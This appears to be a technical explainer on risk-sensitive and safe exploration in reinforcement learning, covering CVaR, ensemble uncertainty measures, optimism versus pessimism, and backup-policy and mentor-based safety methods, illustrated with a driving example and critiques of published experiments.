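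Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, also give an equivalent definition. The CVaR is the lowest mean that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by any factor up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. With α = 0.1 the largest factor is 10, so the opponent raises the crash rate from 5% to 50%, and the mean becomes 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 6 = −2. An agent that uses CVaR therefore has some protection against underestimating the crash rate, but none if it has never seen a crash and gives crashes a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

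### What is wrong with variance?

An agent that penalises variance or standard deviation avoids unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. Suppose a third route returns 4 on 95% of trips and 20 on the other 5%, when a shortcut is open. Its mean is 4.8 and its standard deviation is 3.49, the same as for fast driving. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the route scores about 3.1, so the agent chooses to drive slowly for a certain 4, although the new route never returns less than that. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the new route is 4, the same as for slow driving.

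Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, argue that agents should use coherent risk measures, a class that comes from finance. For a score where higher is better, coherence requires the following:

- An action whose return is never lower than another's does not get a lower score.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score.
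- Two risks taken together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores.

CVaR meets all four conditions. In the shortcut example, an agent that subtracts enough variance or standard deviation from the mean violates the first condition, although Eriksson and colleagues list standard deviation among the coherent measures. Variance also violates the second condition. An agent that maximises the mean minus the variance scores fast driving at 5.2 − 12.16, or about −7, and drives slowly. Dividing every reward by 20 would change the scores to 0.26 − 0.03 = 0.23 for fast driving and 0.20 for slow driving, so the agent would drive fast on the same road.

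A single low quantile violates the last condition. At level 0.06, the quantile of one fast trip's return is 6, because crashes make up only 5% of trips. The chance of at least one crash in two independent trips is 9.75%, so the same quantile of their total return is −4, which is below the sum of the separate quantiles, 12. The CVaR at this level is −7.3 for each trip, which sums to −14.7, and the CVaR of the total return is higher, at −4.7.

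### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent that maximises the mean return can ignore the rewards it has already collected when choosing its next action, but an agent that optimises CVaR may need to take them into account.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that on 5% of days the agent loses 20 points to a traffic jam before it chooses its speed. The worst tenth of days then includes all the jam days and an equal number of ordinary days. Driving slowly on ordinary days keeps crashes out of that tenth. On jam days every possible result already belongs to it, so the agent does best by driving fast, which maximises the mean. This plan has a CVaR of −5.4 at α = 0.1, compared with −6 for always driving slowly and −12 for always driving fast.

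After the jam, however, an agent that computes the CVaR of the remaining trip gets −2 for driving fast and 4 for driving slowly, so it abandons the plan and drives slowly. Researchers call this conflict time inconsistency. The road ahead is the same on both kinds of day, so a policy whose only input is the road ahead cannot carry out the best plan.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a running total of past rewards to the state. The driving agent could then tell a jam day from an ordinary one. The running total can take any value, which makes learning harder, so some researchers instead track a risk level between 0 and 1 that changes as events unfold. Godbout and Durand constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate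 policy for each. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) presents a version of the running-total method that spreads the learning signal over the whole episode and provably converges when the problem has finitely many states.

Another option is to apply CVaR again at every step, which makes the agent's plans consistent. But *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) warns that this compounds the caution. Over ten fast trips, the mean total return is 52, and the worst tenth of totals averages about 28. An agent that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes for each trip separately counts every trip as −2, for a total of −20.

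As a shortcut, many deep agents choose in each state the action whose return distribution has the highest CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this rule finds neither the best plan for the whole episode nor the best step-by-step policy. In the traffic example, the rule gives −6 instead of −5.4. The loss is small here, but an agent that follows the rule with α = 0.1 does not necessarily maximise the average return of its worst tenth of episodes.

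### Four scores for two members

CVaR applies to one distribution, but an ensemble predicts several. In the earlier example of fast driving, member A predicts the quantiles (−10, 6, 6, 6) and member B predicts (6, 6, 6, 6).

A weighted penalty subtracts a multiple of each uncertainty from the overall mean, which is 4 here. The definitions of Clements and colleagues give variances of 12 for aleatoric and 16 for epistemic uncertainty, so with a weight of 0.5 on each standard deviation the score is 4 − 1.7 − 2 = 0.3. With weights of 2 it is −10.9, which is lower than any return that either member predicts. The penalty would be just as large if the members disagreed about an unusually high return. If A predicted (6, 6, 6, 22) instead, the mean would be 8 and the variances would stay at 12 and 16. With weights of 1 the score would then be about 0.5, so the agent would drive slowly for a return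 of 4 even though neither member predicted a return below 6.

The other three scores use CVaR:

- **Average CVaR** is the mean of the members' own CVaRs.
- **Pooled CVaR** comes from mixing all the members' predictions into one distribution and taking the CVaR of the mixture.
- **Composite risk** applies a risk measure to each member's distribution and then applies a risk measure across the members' results. Here it is the CVaR of each member, averaged over the worse half of the members.

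| Score for fast driving | Worst eighth | Worst quarter | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CVaR | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Pooled CVaR | −10 | −2 | 2 |
| Composite risk | −10 | −10 | −2 |

At the worst eighth, A's CVaR is −10 and B's is 6, so their average is −2. The pooled distribution has eight equally likely values, one of which is −10, so its CVaR at that level is −10. At the worst quarter, the pooled tail also includes one return of 6, which raises its mean to −2. Composite risk stays at −10 because the worse half of the ensemble contains only A.

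The pooled CVaR is never higher than the average CVaR. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) states this as a theorem and uses pooled CVaR to train a small off-road car. Its printed proof averages the members' returns where it should mix their distributions, but the theorem is correct and has a short proof using the imaginary opponent. Under the average CVaR, the opponent can change the probabilities within each member's distribution but not the member's total weight. Under the pooled CVaR, the opponent can make all the same changes and can also move weight from optimistic members to pessimistic ones, so it can push the expected return at least as low.

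Stachowicz and Levine also prove that the gap between the two scores is at most the average Wasserstein distance between the pooled tail and each member's tail. The gap and the bound are both 8 for the worst eighth of outcomes, but for the worst quarter the gap is zero while the bound is still 8. Pooled CVaR can therefore be unaffected by a serious disagreement between members, and Stachowicz and Levine construct a similar example. In their tests with random mixtures of bell curves, however, the gap grew with the distance between the tails.

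Eriksson and colleagues prove that composite risk is coherent whenever both of its parts are. They also show that if CVaR replaces variance in the additive formula, the total reduces to the average CVaR. They call this additive risk, and it is the special case of composite risk with no extra caution across members. To compare the two, they generated data from mixtures of 100 Gaussians and tested how well each measure estimated the CVaR of the pooled data. The additive estimate was too optimistic, especially at small α, and the composite estimate was closer. However, an agent can calculate the pooled CVaR directly.

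Composite risk also uses a smaller tail than its settings suggest. If the agent takes the worst quarter of each distribution and then the worst half of the members, the opponent can multiply some probabilities by 4 × 2 = 8, the same limit as for a pooled CVaR at the worst eighth. The composite score is never lower than that pooled CVaR, and in the table both are −10. An experiment that compares composite and average CVaR at the same α therefore also compares a more cautious agent with a less cautious one.

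CVaR can also help measure disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' CVaRs. With CVaR taken over the worst quarter of outcomes, this variance is 64 for A and B, but it would be zero if they disagreed only about the windfall.

### Crashes on a simulated highway

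Eriksson and colleagues tested composite risk with SENTINEL-4, an ensemble of four C51 networks, each trained on a random third of the agent's experience. For each action, the agent computes the CVaR of each network's distribution at α = 0.25, then takes the CVaR of the four results, again at α = 0.25. It chooses the action with the highest score. With four equally weighted networks, the second CVaR equals the lowest of the four results.

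The weights are not quite equal, however. The paper describes a scheme that favours members whose distributions are close to the ensemble's average, but the printed formula gives more weight to members farther from it. In the paper's worked example, members with distances of 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74 from the average receive weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34.

The agents drove on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. An episode ended after a crash or 40 time steps, and the reward depended on speed and on staying in the right lane. The researchers trained each agent 20 times and counted its crashes during training:

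| Agent | Mean crashes | Standard error | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN | 1,061 | 14 | 24.5 |
| One C51 network, risk-neutral | 840 | 150 | 26.0 |
| Four networks, additive CVaR | 646 | 128 | 26.8 |
| Four networks, risk-neutral | 617 | 100 | 26.6 |
| Four networks, composite CVaR | 341 | 44 | 27.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about how long training lasted. The main text and the list of settings give 100,000 steps, but the caption of the crash plot gives a million. The shorter figure is more likely because it appears in both descriptions of the set-up. At that length, each run would have had at least 2,500 episodes, so the composite agent would have crashed in fewer than 14% of its episodes and UA-DQN in up to 42%.

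Composite risk had about 45% fewer crashes than the risk-neutral ensemble. The difference of 276 crashes is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Composite risk also had a slightly higher return, because a crash ends the episode and forfeits later rewards. Additive CVaR did no better than ignoring risk. Using four networks instead of one appeared to prevent 222 crashes, but that difference is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

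The composite agent was safer in this simulator, but these results don't show that composing the two risks was the reason. With both levels at 0.25, the opponent's limit is 16 for composite risk and 4 for additive risk. An additive agent with a smaller α or an agent with pooled CVaR might have crashed just as rarely, but the highway test included neither.

The comparison with UA-DQN is even weaker, because UA-DQN seeks out actions with high epistemic uncertainty, while SENTINEL avoids them. Eriksson and colleagues also gave UA-DQN a risk penalty of only 0.1 standard deviations and a network with one hidden layer, while SENTINEL's networks had three. SENTINEL-4 took 2.6 times as long to train as UA-DQN and 3.4 times as long as the single C51 network.

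In a smaller test, where the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, even a risk-neutral ensemble reduced the number of falls during training, from about 5,300 with one network to 3,500 with eight. However, training took 35 times as long.

### Do additive formulas make agents reckless?

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023) argue in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* that adding the two uncertainties leads to excessive risk-taking. They say a weighted sum understates the effect of epistemic uncertainty, because only that part shrinks during training.

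The theorems above support a version of this claim for the average CVaR, because averaging doesn't account for the possibility that the pessimistic members are right. For a weighted penalty, whether the claim holds depends on the weights. An agent that subtracts two standard deviations of each kind values fast driving at −10.9 for members A and B, which is not reckless. The main difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which weights are right, and the same weights can make the agent too cautious in one state and too bold in another.

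Malekzadeh and colleagues instead propose learning one return distribution that includes the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates. They model the return as a mixture of five normal distributions and treat the parameters of these distributions as uncertain. The agent then maximises the mean of the combined distribution minus its variance. This score is not a coherent risk measure, and changing the units of reward could change the agent's behaviour, as in the example with rewards divided by 20.

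Over ten runs on two Atari games and a highway driving simulator, the method earned more reward than three other methods, one of which used an additive formula. The agent that used only epistemic uncertainty did much worse in the driving simulator than on the Atari games. The simulator's rewards penalise unsafe driving, but the researchers did not report how often the agents crashed, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about risk-taking.

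### Penalising disagreement alone

An agent could also ignore aleatoric uncertainty and penalise only disagreement. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, using a simulated bus line with 22 stops where the agent decides how long to hold each bus to keep the buses evenly spaced. Passenger arrivals and travel speeds are random, so outcomes vary a lot even in familiar situations.

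The "Epistemic-Only" agent had ten value networks and scored each action by the mean of their predictions minus two standard deviations. It was the least stable version tested. Over the last 100 training episodes of three runs, its average reward was −926,000, compared with −435,000 for the full method, and one run collapsed almost completely. A policy that never held a bus scored −841,000 in a single simulated run, and a simple rule for evening out the gaps between buses scored −437,000.

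The full method's "aleatoric" part is a bonus based on the size of the network's weights, which does not measure randomness in the environment. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding from the labels that the Epistemic-Only agent mistook random variation for ignorance. In a more carefully matched test, adding the bonus lowered the reward in all three runs, so the lack of an aleatoric term does not explain why the Epistemic-Only agent failed.

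Another of their tests suggests that too much pessimism in the temporal-difference targets can make a policy worse. Some agents use the lowest of the ten networks' estimates for the next state, which is like composite risk with the most cautious setting across members. Each target feeds into the targets for earlier states, so the pessimism compounds, as it does when an agent applies CVaR at every step. Replacing the lowest estimate with the mean increased the reward in all three runs, by about 24,000 on average late in training, and the average error in the value estimates went from −673 to +16. The study measured reward and not failures, so it doesn't show that excessive pessimism makes a policy less safe.

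Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues against any epistemic pessimism in the targets because an agent should visit unfamiliar actions to learn about them. Özalp's agent uses a single network to predict the spread caused by the next step alone, and subtracts a multiple of that spread from its targets. This controlled overestimation on standard benchmarks without an ensemble, and also made the agent risk-averse in stochastic environments.

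### A crash that nobody has recorded

None of the four scores helps if every member makes the same mistake. After twenty safe fast trips, all four scores would be 6, whatever the weights or the level of caution.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a credal set, which contains every probability that fits the data reasonably well, whether or not a trained network predicts it. If the crash rate is *p*, the probability of *n* safe trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the agent keeps every rate for which this probability is at least 0.05, then after twenty safe trips its credal set still includes rates up to 13.9%. The agent computes the CVaR at α = 0.1 using the highest of these rates, gets −10, and therefore drives slowly.

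In one driving test, a short route crossed three dangerous squares and led to a crash on about 27% of drives, while a detour was safe. The agents planned from a fixed set of records, and the researchers varied how many observations of the dangerous squares it contained. An agent that maximised the estimated mean always took the short route. An agent that applied CVaR to the estimated crash rates also took it whenever the records contained no crash. The agent that combined CVaR with a credal set never crashed, however few observations it had.

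This protection makes the agent slow to accept that a safe action is safe. Even if fast driving never caused a crash, the agent in the example would need records of 239 fast trips before it preferred to drive fast. It would not make those trips itself, so somebody else would have to supply the data, as Löhr and colleagues did in their test.

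## Whether to explore or avoid what is unknown

A cautious agent and an exploring agent respond in opposite ways to the same uncertainty about the crash rate. The cautious agent of Löhr and colleagues would accept fast driving only after someone else had made 239 safe trips, whereas an agent built to explore would make those trips itself.

An optimistic agent scores an action at μ + λσ and a pessimistic agent scores it at μ − λσ, where μ is the action's estimated mean return, σ is its epistemic standard deviation, and λ sets how much the uncertainty changes the score. After twenty fast trips with one crash, μ for fast driving is 5.2 and σ is about 0.78. With λ = 2, fast driving scores 6.76 for the optimistic agent and 3.64 for the pessimistic agent. Slow driving always returns 4, so the optimistic agent drives fast and the pessimistic agent drives slowly.

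### The case for trying

The argument for optimism has four premises: the unknown action may be better than the best known one, trying it will show whether it is, the agent will have many later chances to use what it learns, and a bad result does limited harm and lets the agent carry on. If all four hold, an optimistic agent cannot stay wrong for long, because either the action really is good or trying it lowers its score until the agent stops choosing it.

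Suppose the true crash rate is 20%, so returns from fast driving have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 6.4. If the agent's experience matches that rate, it keeps driving fast until 2.8 + 2 × 6.4/√n falls below 4, which takes about 114 trips and 23 crashes. It earns 1.2 fewer points per trip than it would by driving slowly, or about 137 fewer in total. If the crash rate is 5% instead, driving fast earns 1.2 more points per trip than driving slowly, so an agent with thousands of trips ahead of it should find out which rate is right.

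The last premise is often false outside a simulator. If a crash wrecks the car when 1,000 trips remain, the agent loses about 4,000 points it could have earned by driving slowly. At a crash rate of 5%, one fast trip therefore loses the agent 200 points on average and gains it at most 2.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces the problem to an assumption called ergodicity, which means the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Many exploration methods with strong guarantees rely on it, but most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them. The paper's method picks the most exploratory policy among those it can guarantee to be safe. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

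Many guarantees also depend on averages. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than some standard, such as the best policy, would have earned, and a typical theorem shows that the average regret per step approaches zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that such a theorem still permits any number of serious mistakes. An agent that has crashed 100 times after 10,000 trips and 1,000 times after a million has cut its average from 1% to 0.1%, even though it has crashed 900 more times.

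*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run, in any environment, has to try everything infinitely often. For any given event, the agent therefore eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. Its own destruction is one such event, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

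### The case for avoiding

The pessimist argues that an unknown action may be disastrous, that the agent could not undo the disaster or make up for the lost reward, and that the agent already knows a tolerable alternative. This argument is persuasive for a car that one crash would wreck.

Its weakness is that an agent that avoids an action because it is uncertain about it collects no data that would reduce the uncertainty. The pessimistic agent above drives slowly, so its score for fast driving never changes from 3.64. Fourteen more fast trips at about the same crash rate would have raised the score above 4. If the true rate is 5%, the agent loses an average of 1.2 points on every remaining trip because it stopped driving fast fourteen trips too early.

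The third premise can also fail. Early in training, every action is unfamiliar, and subtracting the same penalty from all of them leaves their order unchanged. Pessimism helps only once the agent has some reason to regard one option as safe. It also depends on an accurate σ. After twenty safe trips, a resampled ensemble gives fast driving a σ of zero, so optimistic and pessimistic agents both drive fast.

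### Three rules for exploring

One standard exploration rule is the optimistic bonus, μ + λσ. In Thompson sampling, the agent instead randomly draws one plausible mean return for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Bootstrapped DQN approximates Thompson sampling, and UA-DQN combines it with a penalty for risk.

With this rule, the unlucky agent that crashes once in its first five fast trips, and so averages 2.8, does not have to give up fast driving for good. Its σ is 6.4/√5, or about 2.9. If its belief follows a bell curve, a draw exceeds 4 about a third of the time, so a Thompson sampler drives fast on about one trip in three and can correct its mistake. If the crash rate really is 20%, the chance of driving fast falls to about 2% after 114 fast trips.

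Neither rule considers how much a trial will teach. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this matters because some returns are much noisier than others and so teach the agent less. They adapted information-directed sampling, a method from simpler problems in which the agent chooses repeatedly in a single state. The agent takes the action with the lowest ratio of squared regret to information:

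Δ(s, a)² / I(s, a).

The agent cannot know its true regret, so it uses a cautious estimate, the highest plausible value of any action minus the lowest plausible value of this one:

Δ(s, a) = max [μ(s, a′) + λσ(s, a′)] − [μ(s, a) − λσ(s, a)].

The maximum runs over all actions a′. The information gain has the same form as UPER's replay priority:

I(s, a) = log(1 + σ(s, a)²/ρ(s, a)²),

plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here μ and σ come from the ten heads of a Bootstrapped DQN. The noise ρ² is the variance of the return distribution, which a separate C51 head learns, divided by the average variance over all actions. Epistemic uncertainty therefore counts against an action in the top of the ratio and in its favour in the bottom, while aleatoric uncertainty only counts against it.

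Suppose an agent knows one road well and is considering two new ones. With λ = 1, the rule gives:

| Road | μ | σ | ρ² | Estimated regret | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual road | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| New, quiet | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.10 | 3.6 |
| New, busy | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 9.9 |

An agent with an optimistic bonus of one standard deviation scores the usual road at 4.2 and both new roads at 4.5, so it has no preference between the new ones. Information-directed sampling picks the quiet road and ranks the usual road above the busy one.

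This was a strong result on Atari in 2018. Over 55 games, Bootstrapped DQN had a mean score of 553% of the human baseline and a median of 139%. Nearly the same agent, with the new rule and a constant ρ², reached 757% and 187%, although it also used a different optimiser. Learning ρ² from the return distribution raised the scores to 1,058% and 253%, compared with 1,048% and 218% for IQN. The C51 head did not train the layers it shared with the other heads, so this second gain came from better exploration rather than better features.

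The rule offers less protection against crashes. Like other penalties on variance, it penalizes a road for occasional windfalls as well as for crashes. A road where the agent has not yet crashed can also look free of noise, which makes it seem especially informative. Nikolov and colleagues encountered a version of this problem and set a minimum of 0.25 on ρ² to keep the agent from fixating on "noiseless" actions.

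### Optimism about the icy road

Recent work has concentrated on making the bonus itself more reliable. An epistemic value function estimates both the value of an action and the agent's uncertainty about that value, including uncertainty about later steps. Diaz-Bone and colleagues, whose changes to prior functions came up earlier, built such a function into an exploring agent called DEVOTE. Its optimistic value is

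b(s, a) + β × the average over members of [|c + g| + u](s, a).

The network *b* estimates the ordinary value, and *c* learns to cancel each member's prior function *g*. The network *u* learns the discounted sum, over later steps, of the error that remains, |c + g|. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling along a route, and the researchers found that it gave a stronger exploration signal.

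In the earlier example, the two members had priors of −3 and 2 on the dry road and −7 and 3 on the icy one, where the agent had never driven. On the dry road, *c* settles at 3 and −2, which cancels the priors. If *c* keeps those values on the icy road, the leftovers are −4 and 1, with an average size of 2.5. If the ordinary estimate is 6 for both roads and β = 1, the icy road scores 8.5 even before the agent counts later steps. The dry road scores 6, so the agent chooses the icy road.

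DEVOTE trains two policies. One maximises the ordinary value, and the other maximises the optimistic value and chooses every action during training. A user who saw only the first policy would therefore know little about how the agent had behaved while learning. The exploring policy's target keeps changing, because places lose their novelty once the agent has visited them. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of the network's neurons became dormant and the policy stalled. Periodically blending its weights with new random ones kept it exploring.

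The researchers then tried two harder tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to get round a wall and a robot arm had to move an object to an unknown target. In both, the easy rewards led to a dead end. DEVOTE found the real goal sooner than the other methods and had the highest return, averaged over five runs. These results are good evidence that optimism about value can drive exploration in large problems. However, DEVOTE has no safety constraint, and the researchers measured coverage and return but did not measure damage.

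### Optimistic in the model, pessimistic on the road

An agent can be optimistic when it practices in a learned model and pessimistic when it acts in the real environment. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and tries riskier behavior inside that model. In the real environment, a backup policy takes over before the agent's expected cost exceeds its budget.

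The model is an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, and σ(s, a) measures how much their predictions differ. While practising, the agent receives a bonus proportional to σ, which draws it towards situations the model predicts poorly.

On the road, SOOPER checks every action before taking it. Let C be the discounted cost so far in the episode, *t* the number of steps taken and *d* the budget. The agent goes ahead with its own action only if

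C + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d.

Q_c(s, a) is a deliberately gloomy forecast of the remaining cost if the agent takes this one action and the backup policy drives from then on. It is the expected discounted sum of

c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖

over the remaining steps, where ‖σ‖ is the overall size of the disagreement. If the test fails, the backup policy takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already used 4, and discounting is negligible. On a familiar road, the forecast might be an expected cost of 3 plus an uncertainty penalty of 2. With the 4 already used, the total is 9, so the agent drives on. On a road it hardly knows, the expected cost might be the same but the uncertainty penalty 5. The total is then 12, so the backup policy takes over. An agent that has driven carefully so far has more of its budget left, so it can explore unfamiliar roads that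 the backup policy would avoid.

The agent also learns to avoid handovers when it can do better within the budget. This is because a practice run in the model ends wherever the real agent would have to hand over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there. When the researchers removed this feature, the agent kept running up high costs on two tasks because its practice runs did not account for the backup policy's interventions.

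### What the safety theorem assumes

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget *d* in every episode of training. The proof proceeds step by step from the assumption that the backup policy can meet the budget from the start. The agent chooses its own action only when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking one more action and then following the backup policy, fits within the budget. Switching to the backup policy at the next step would therefore still keep the expected cost within the budget, and after a switch the backup policy stays in control.

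The guarantee covers a per-episode average, not every trip, so the earlier budget of 0.05 would still let the agent drive fast every time. The paper lists constraints on particular states as future work. The method also requires the agent to return to a fresh starting point after each episode, which is impossible if the car is wrecked.

The theorem has five further assumptions, which differ in how much they ask.

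The proof for SOOPER assumes that random disturbances are independent Gaussian noise with constant variance, added to the next state. This fits continual disturbances, such as a slippery steering wheel, better than occasional ones, such as a car appearing from behind a building. According to the paper, the proof extends to a wider class of noise. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its budget when uniform noise of up to 0.25 was added to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

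The environment, reward and cost must change smoothly, at rates with known limits. Costs in the experiments break this rule, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot crosses the edge of a hazard.

The environment's dynamics must also belong to a known family of well-behaved functions, so that data from one place can be used to predict what happens nearby. This assumption lets SOOPER learn about unfamiliar actions gradually instead of avoiding them forever. After learning about 50 km/h, a car can try 52, and the new data reduce the model's uncertainty about 54. The agent in the driving example can't do this because it has only two speeds to choose from.

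The model must also be calibrated, meaning that with high probability, the true next state, apart from noise, lies within the model's range of plausible values everywhere and in every episode. SOOPER's practical version estimates this range from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks. If all the networks make the same mistake, the uncertainty penalty vanishes even though their predictions are wrong.

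Finally, someone has to supply the backup policy, because SOOPER needs one to explore safely and so cannot find it by trial and error. The policy must stay within the budget under every model that is plausible before exploration begins, and the theorem also limits its cost when it starts from other states.

Even when everything holds, the proof calls for a heavy penalty. The weight is

λ = K × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m)w/s,

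where K is a bound on costs and model complexity, *m* is the number of quantities that describe the state, *w* sets the width of the model's plausible range, and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the second factor from 9 to 99. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, larger weights made SOOPER keep to its constraint more reliably, and smaller ones earned more reward.

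A second theorem shows that, if the agent can learn the dynamics quickly enough, the total reward it loses relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, a guarantee that a purely pessimistic agent lacks. As the model improves, its forecasts become less pessimistic and the backup policy takes over less often.

### From simulator to race car

The main tests covered five simulated tasks, with five runs each. The researchers trained backup policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment's, then let each agent learn there. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. SOOPER also matched or beat the reward of every other method that stayed within the budget. Each cost figure was an average over 128 episodes, so individual accidents could have gone unnoticed.

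Another experiment shows how much the agent's success depends on the policies it is given. The researchers halved the size of the goal a simulated robot had to reach, from 0.3 to 0.15, and allowed 200 episodes. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned well. A version whose backup policy only braked also met the constraint, but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn their own policy from scratch did not master the task in time, even with a backup policy to protect them.

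SOOPER also learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, sending it commands 60 times a second. Its backup policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of that policy and kept within its cost budget throughout training. In a second test, the backup policy came from 25,000 recorded steps (about ten minutes) of real driving, and the agent again improved without exceeding the budget.

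This is unusually direct evidence about safety during training, because the car was real and the researchers measured its cost after every round of learning. But they tested only one small car in one arena, with a fresh start each time. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little, and the car could touch things and still stay within the budget.

### Asking for advice

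Besides handing control to a backup policy, an agent can request help when its estimated uncertainty is high, and learn from the answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, an ensemble based on IQN learns to cross simulated intersections that have no traffic lights. It estimates epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' CVaRs, as before, averaged over all actions, and aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the low quantiles of the action it is about to choose.

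The agent requests advice when its estimate of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty is high compared with recent estimates of the same kind. The threshold is a percentile, so it adapts during training but reflects only relative uncertainty. If the threshold were the 90th percentile and uncertainty held steady, each kind would trigger a request on roughly one step in ten, whether the roads were dangerous or harmless.

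Once the agent has asked, it follows the expert for several steps and then has to manage alone for several more, however uncertain it becomes. It stores the expert's actions and their results in its replay buffer and judges them by the same rewards as its own. The researchers tested each trained agent without the expert at three intersections it had never seen:

| Training | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
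|---|---|---|
| IQN without advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step of advice, one alone; advice available for 50% of training | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps of advice, five alone; available for 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps of advice, five alone; available for 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps of advice, five alone; available for 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

The pattern is plausible, since a single step of advice shows the agent only a fragment of a manoeuvre, while too much advice makes it dependent. The differences are modest, however, given only three training runs per method and standard deviations of about 3 to 9 percentage points. The researchers also did not report crashes during training, although safer exploration was their aim.

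The expert in these tests was the simulator's own traffic controller, which had access to the position of every vehicle, including the car behind the building. Its advice can therefore help even with uncertainty that is aleatoric for the agent. A human adviser in the passenger seat would not be able to see the hidden car.

An expert can help an agent learn even if the expert itself performs badly. In one test in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a frozen lake on which a third of the squares were holes, and it slipped sideways 30% of the time. The expert planned the shortest path without accounting for the slipping and never reached the other side. An agent that followed the expert's general route but could deviate from it succeeded in 98.5% of episodes. Agents that used the same expert in three other ways succeeded in 28%,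 4% and 0% of episodes, and a standard agent without an expert never left the start.

That expert supplied a direction that the agent could not find by itself. The agent learned about the holes separately, and falling into one only ended the episode. On a real lake, the agent would have needed an expert that knew where not to step, and using this one as a backup policy would have been fatal.

### Why the help has to come from outside

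A safe policy, a simulator, ten minutes of recorded driving and an all-seeing traffic controller all give the agent knowledge that it did not gain from its own trials. The theory suggests that some outside knowledge is necessary. Plaut and colleagues call the problem hopeless if an agent can learn only by trying actions directly, because any untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster". They note that two earlier methods guarantee safety without outside help during learning, but only by assuming a known safe policy, regular resets and observable safety costs.

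Their own agent has none of these, but it can ask a mentor. They score it by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is a much stricter measure than the average. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

Access to a mentor is not enough. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can become independent if two further conditions hold. First, advice for one situation must be nearly right in similar ones. For example, what the mentor does on a wet road must be a fair guide to what to do on a slightly wetter one. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Then both the total extra risk and the rate of asking fall towards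 zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment and who never get a fresh start.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, leave all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident about familiar situations, but it still believes that anything new might lead to −L. When its predicted value drops to −1 or below, the mentor takes over. With L = 100, a 2% belief that a new situation leads permanently to −L is enough to trigger this, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

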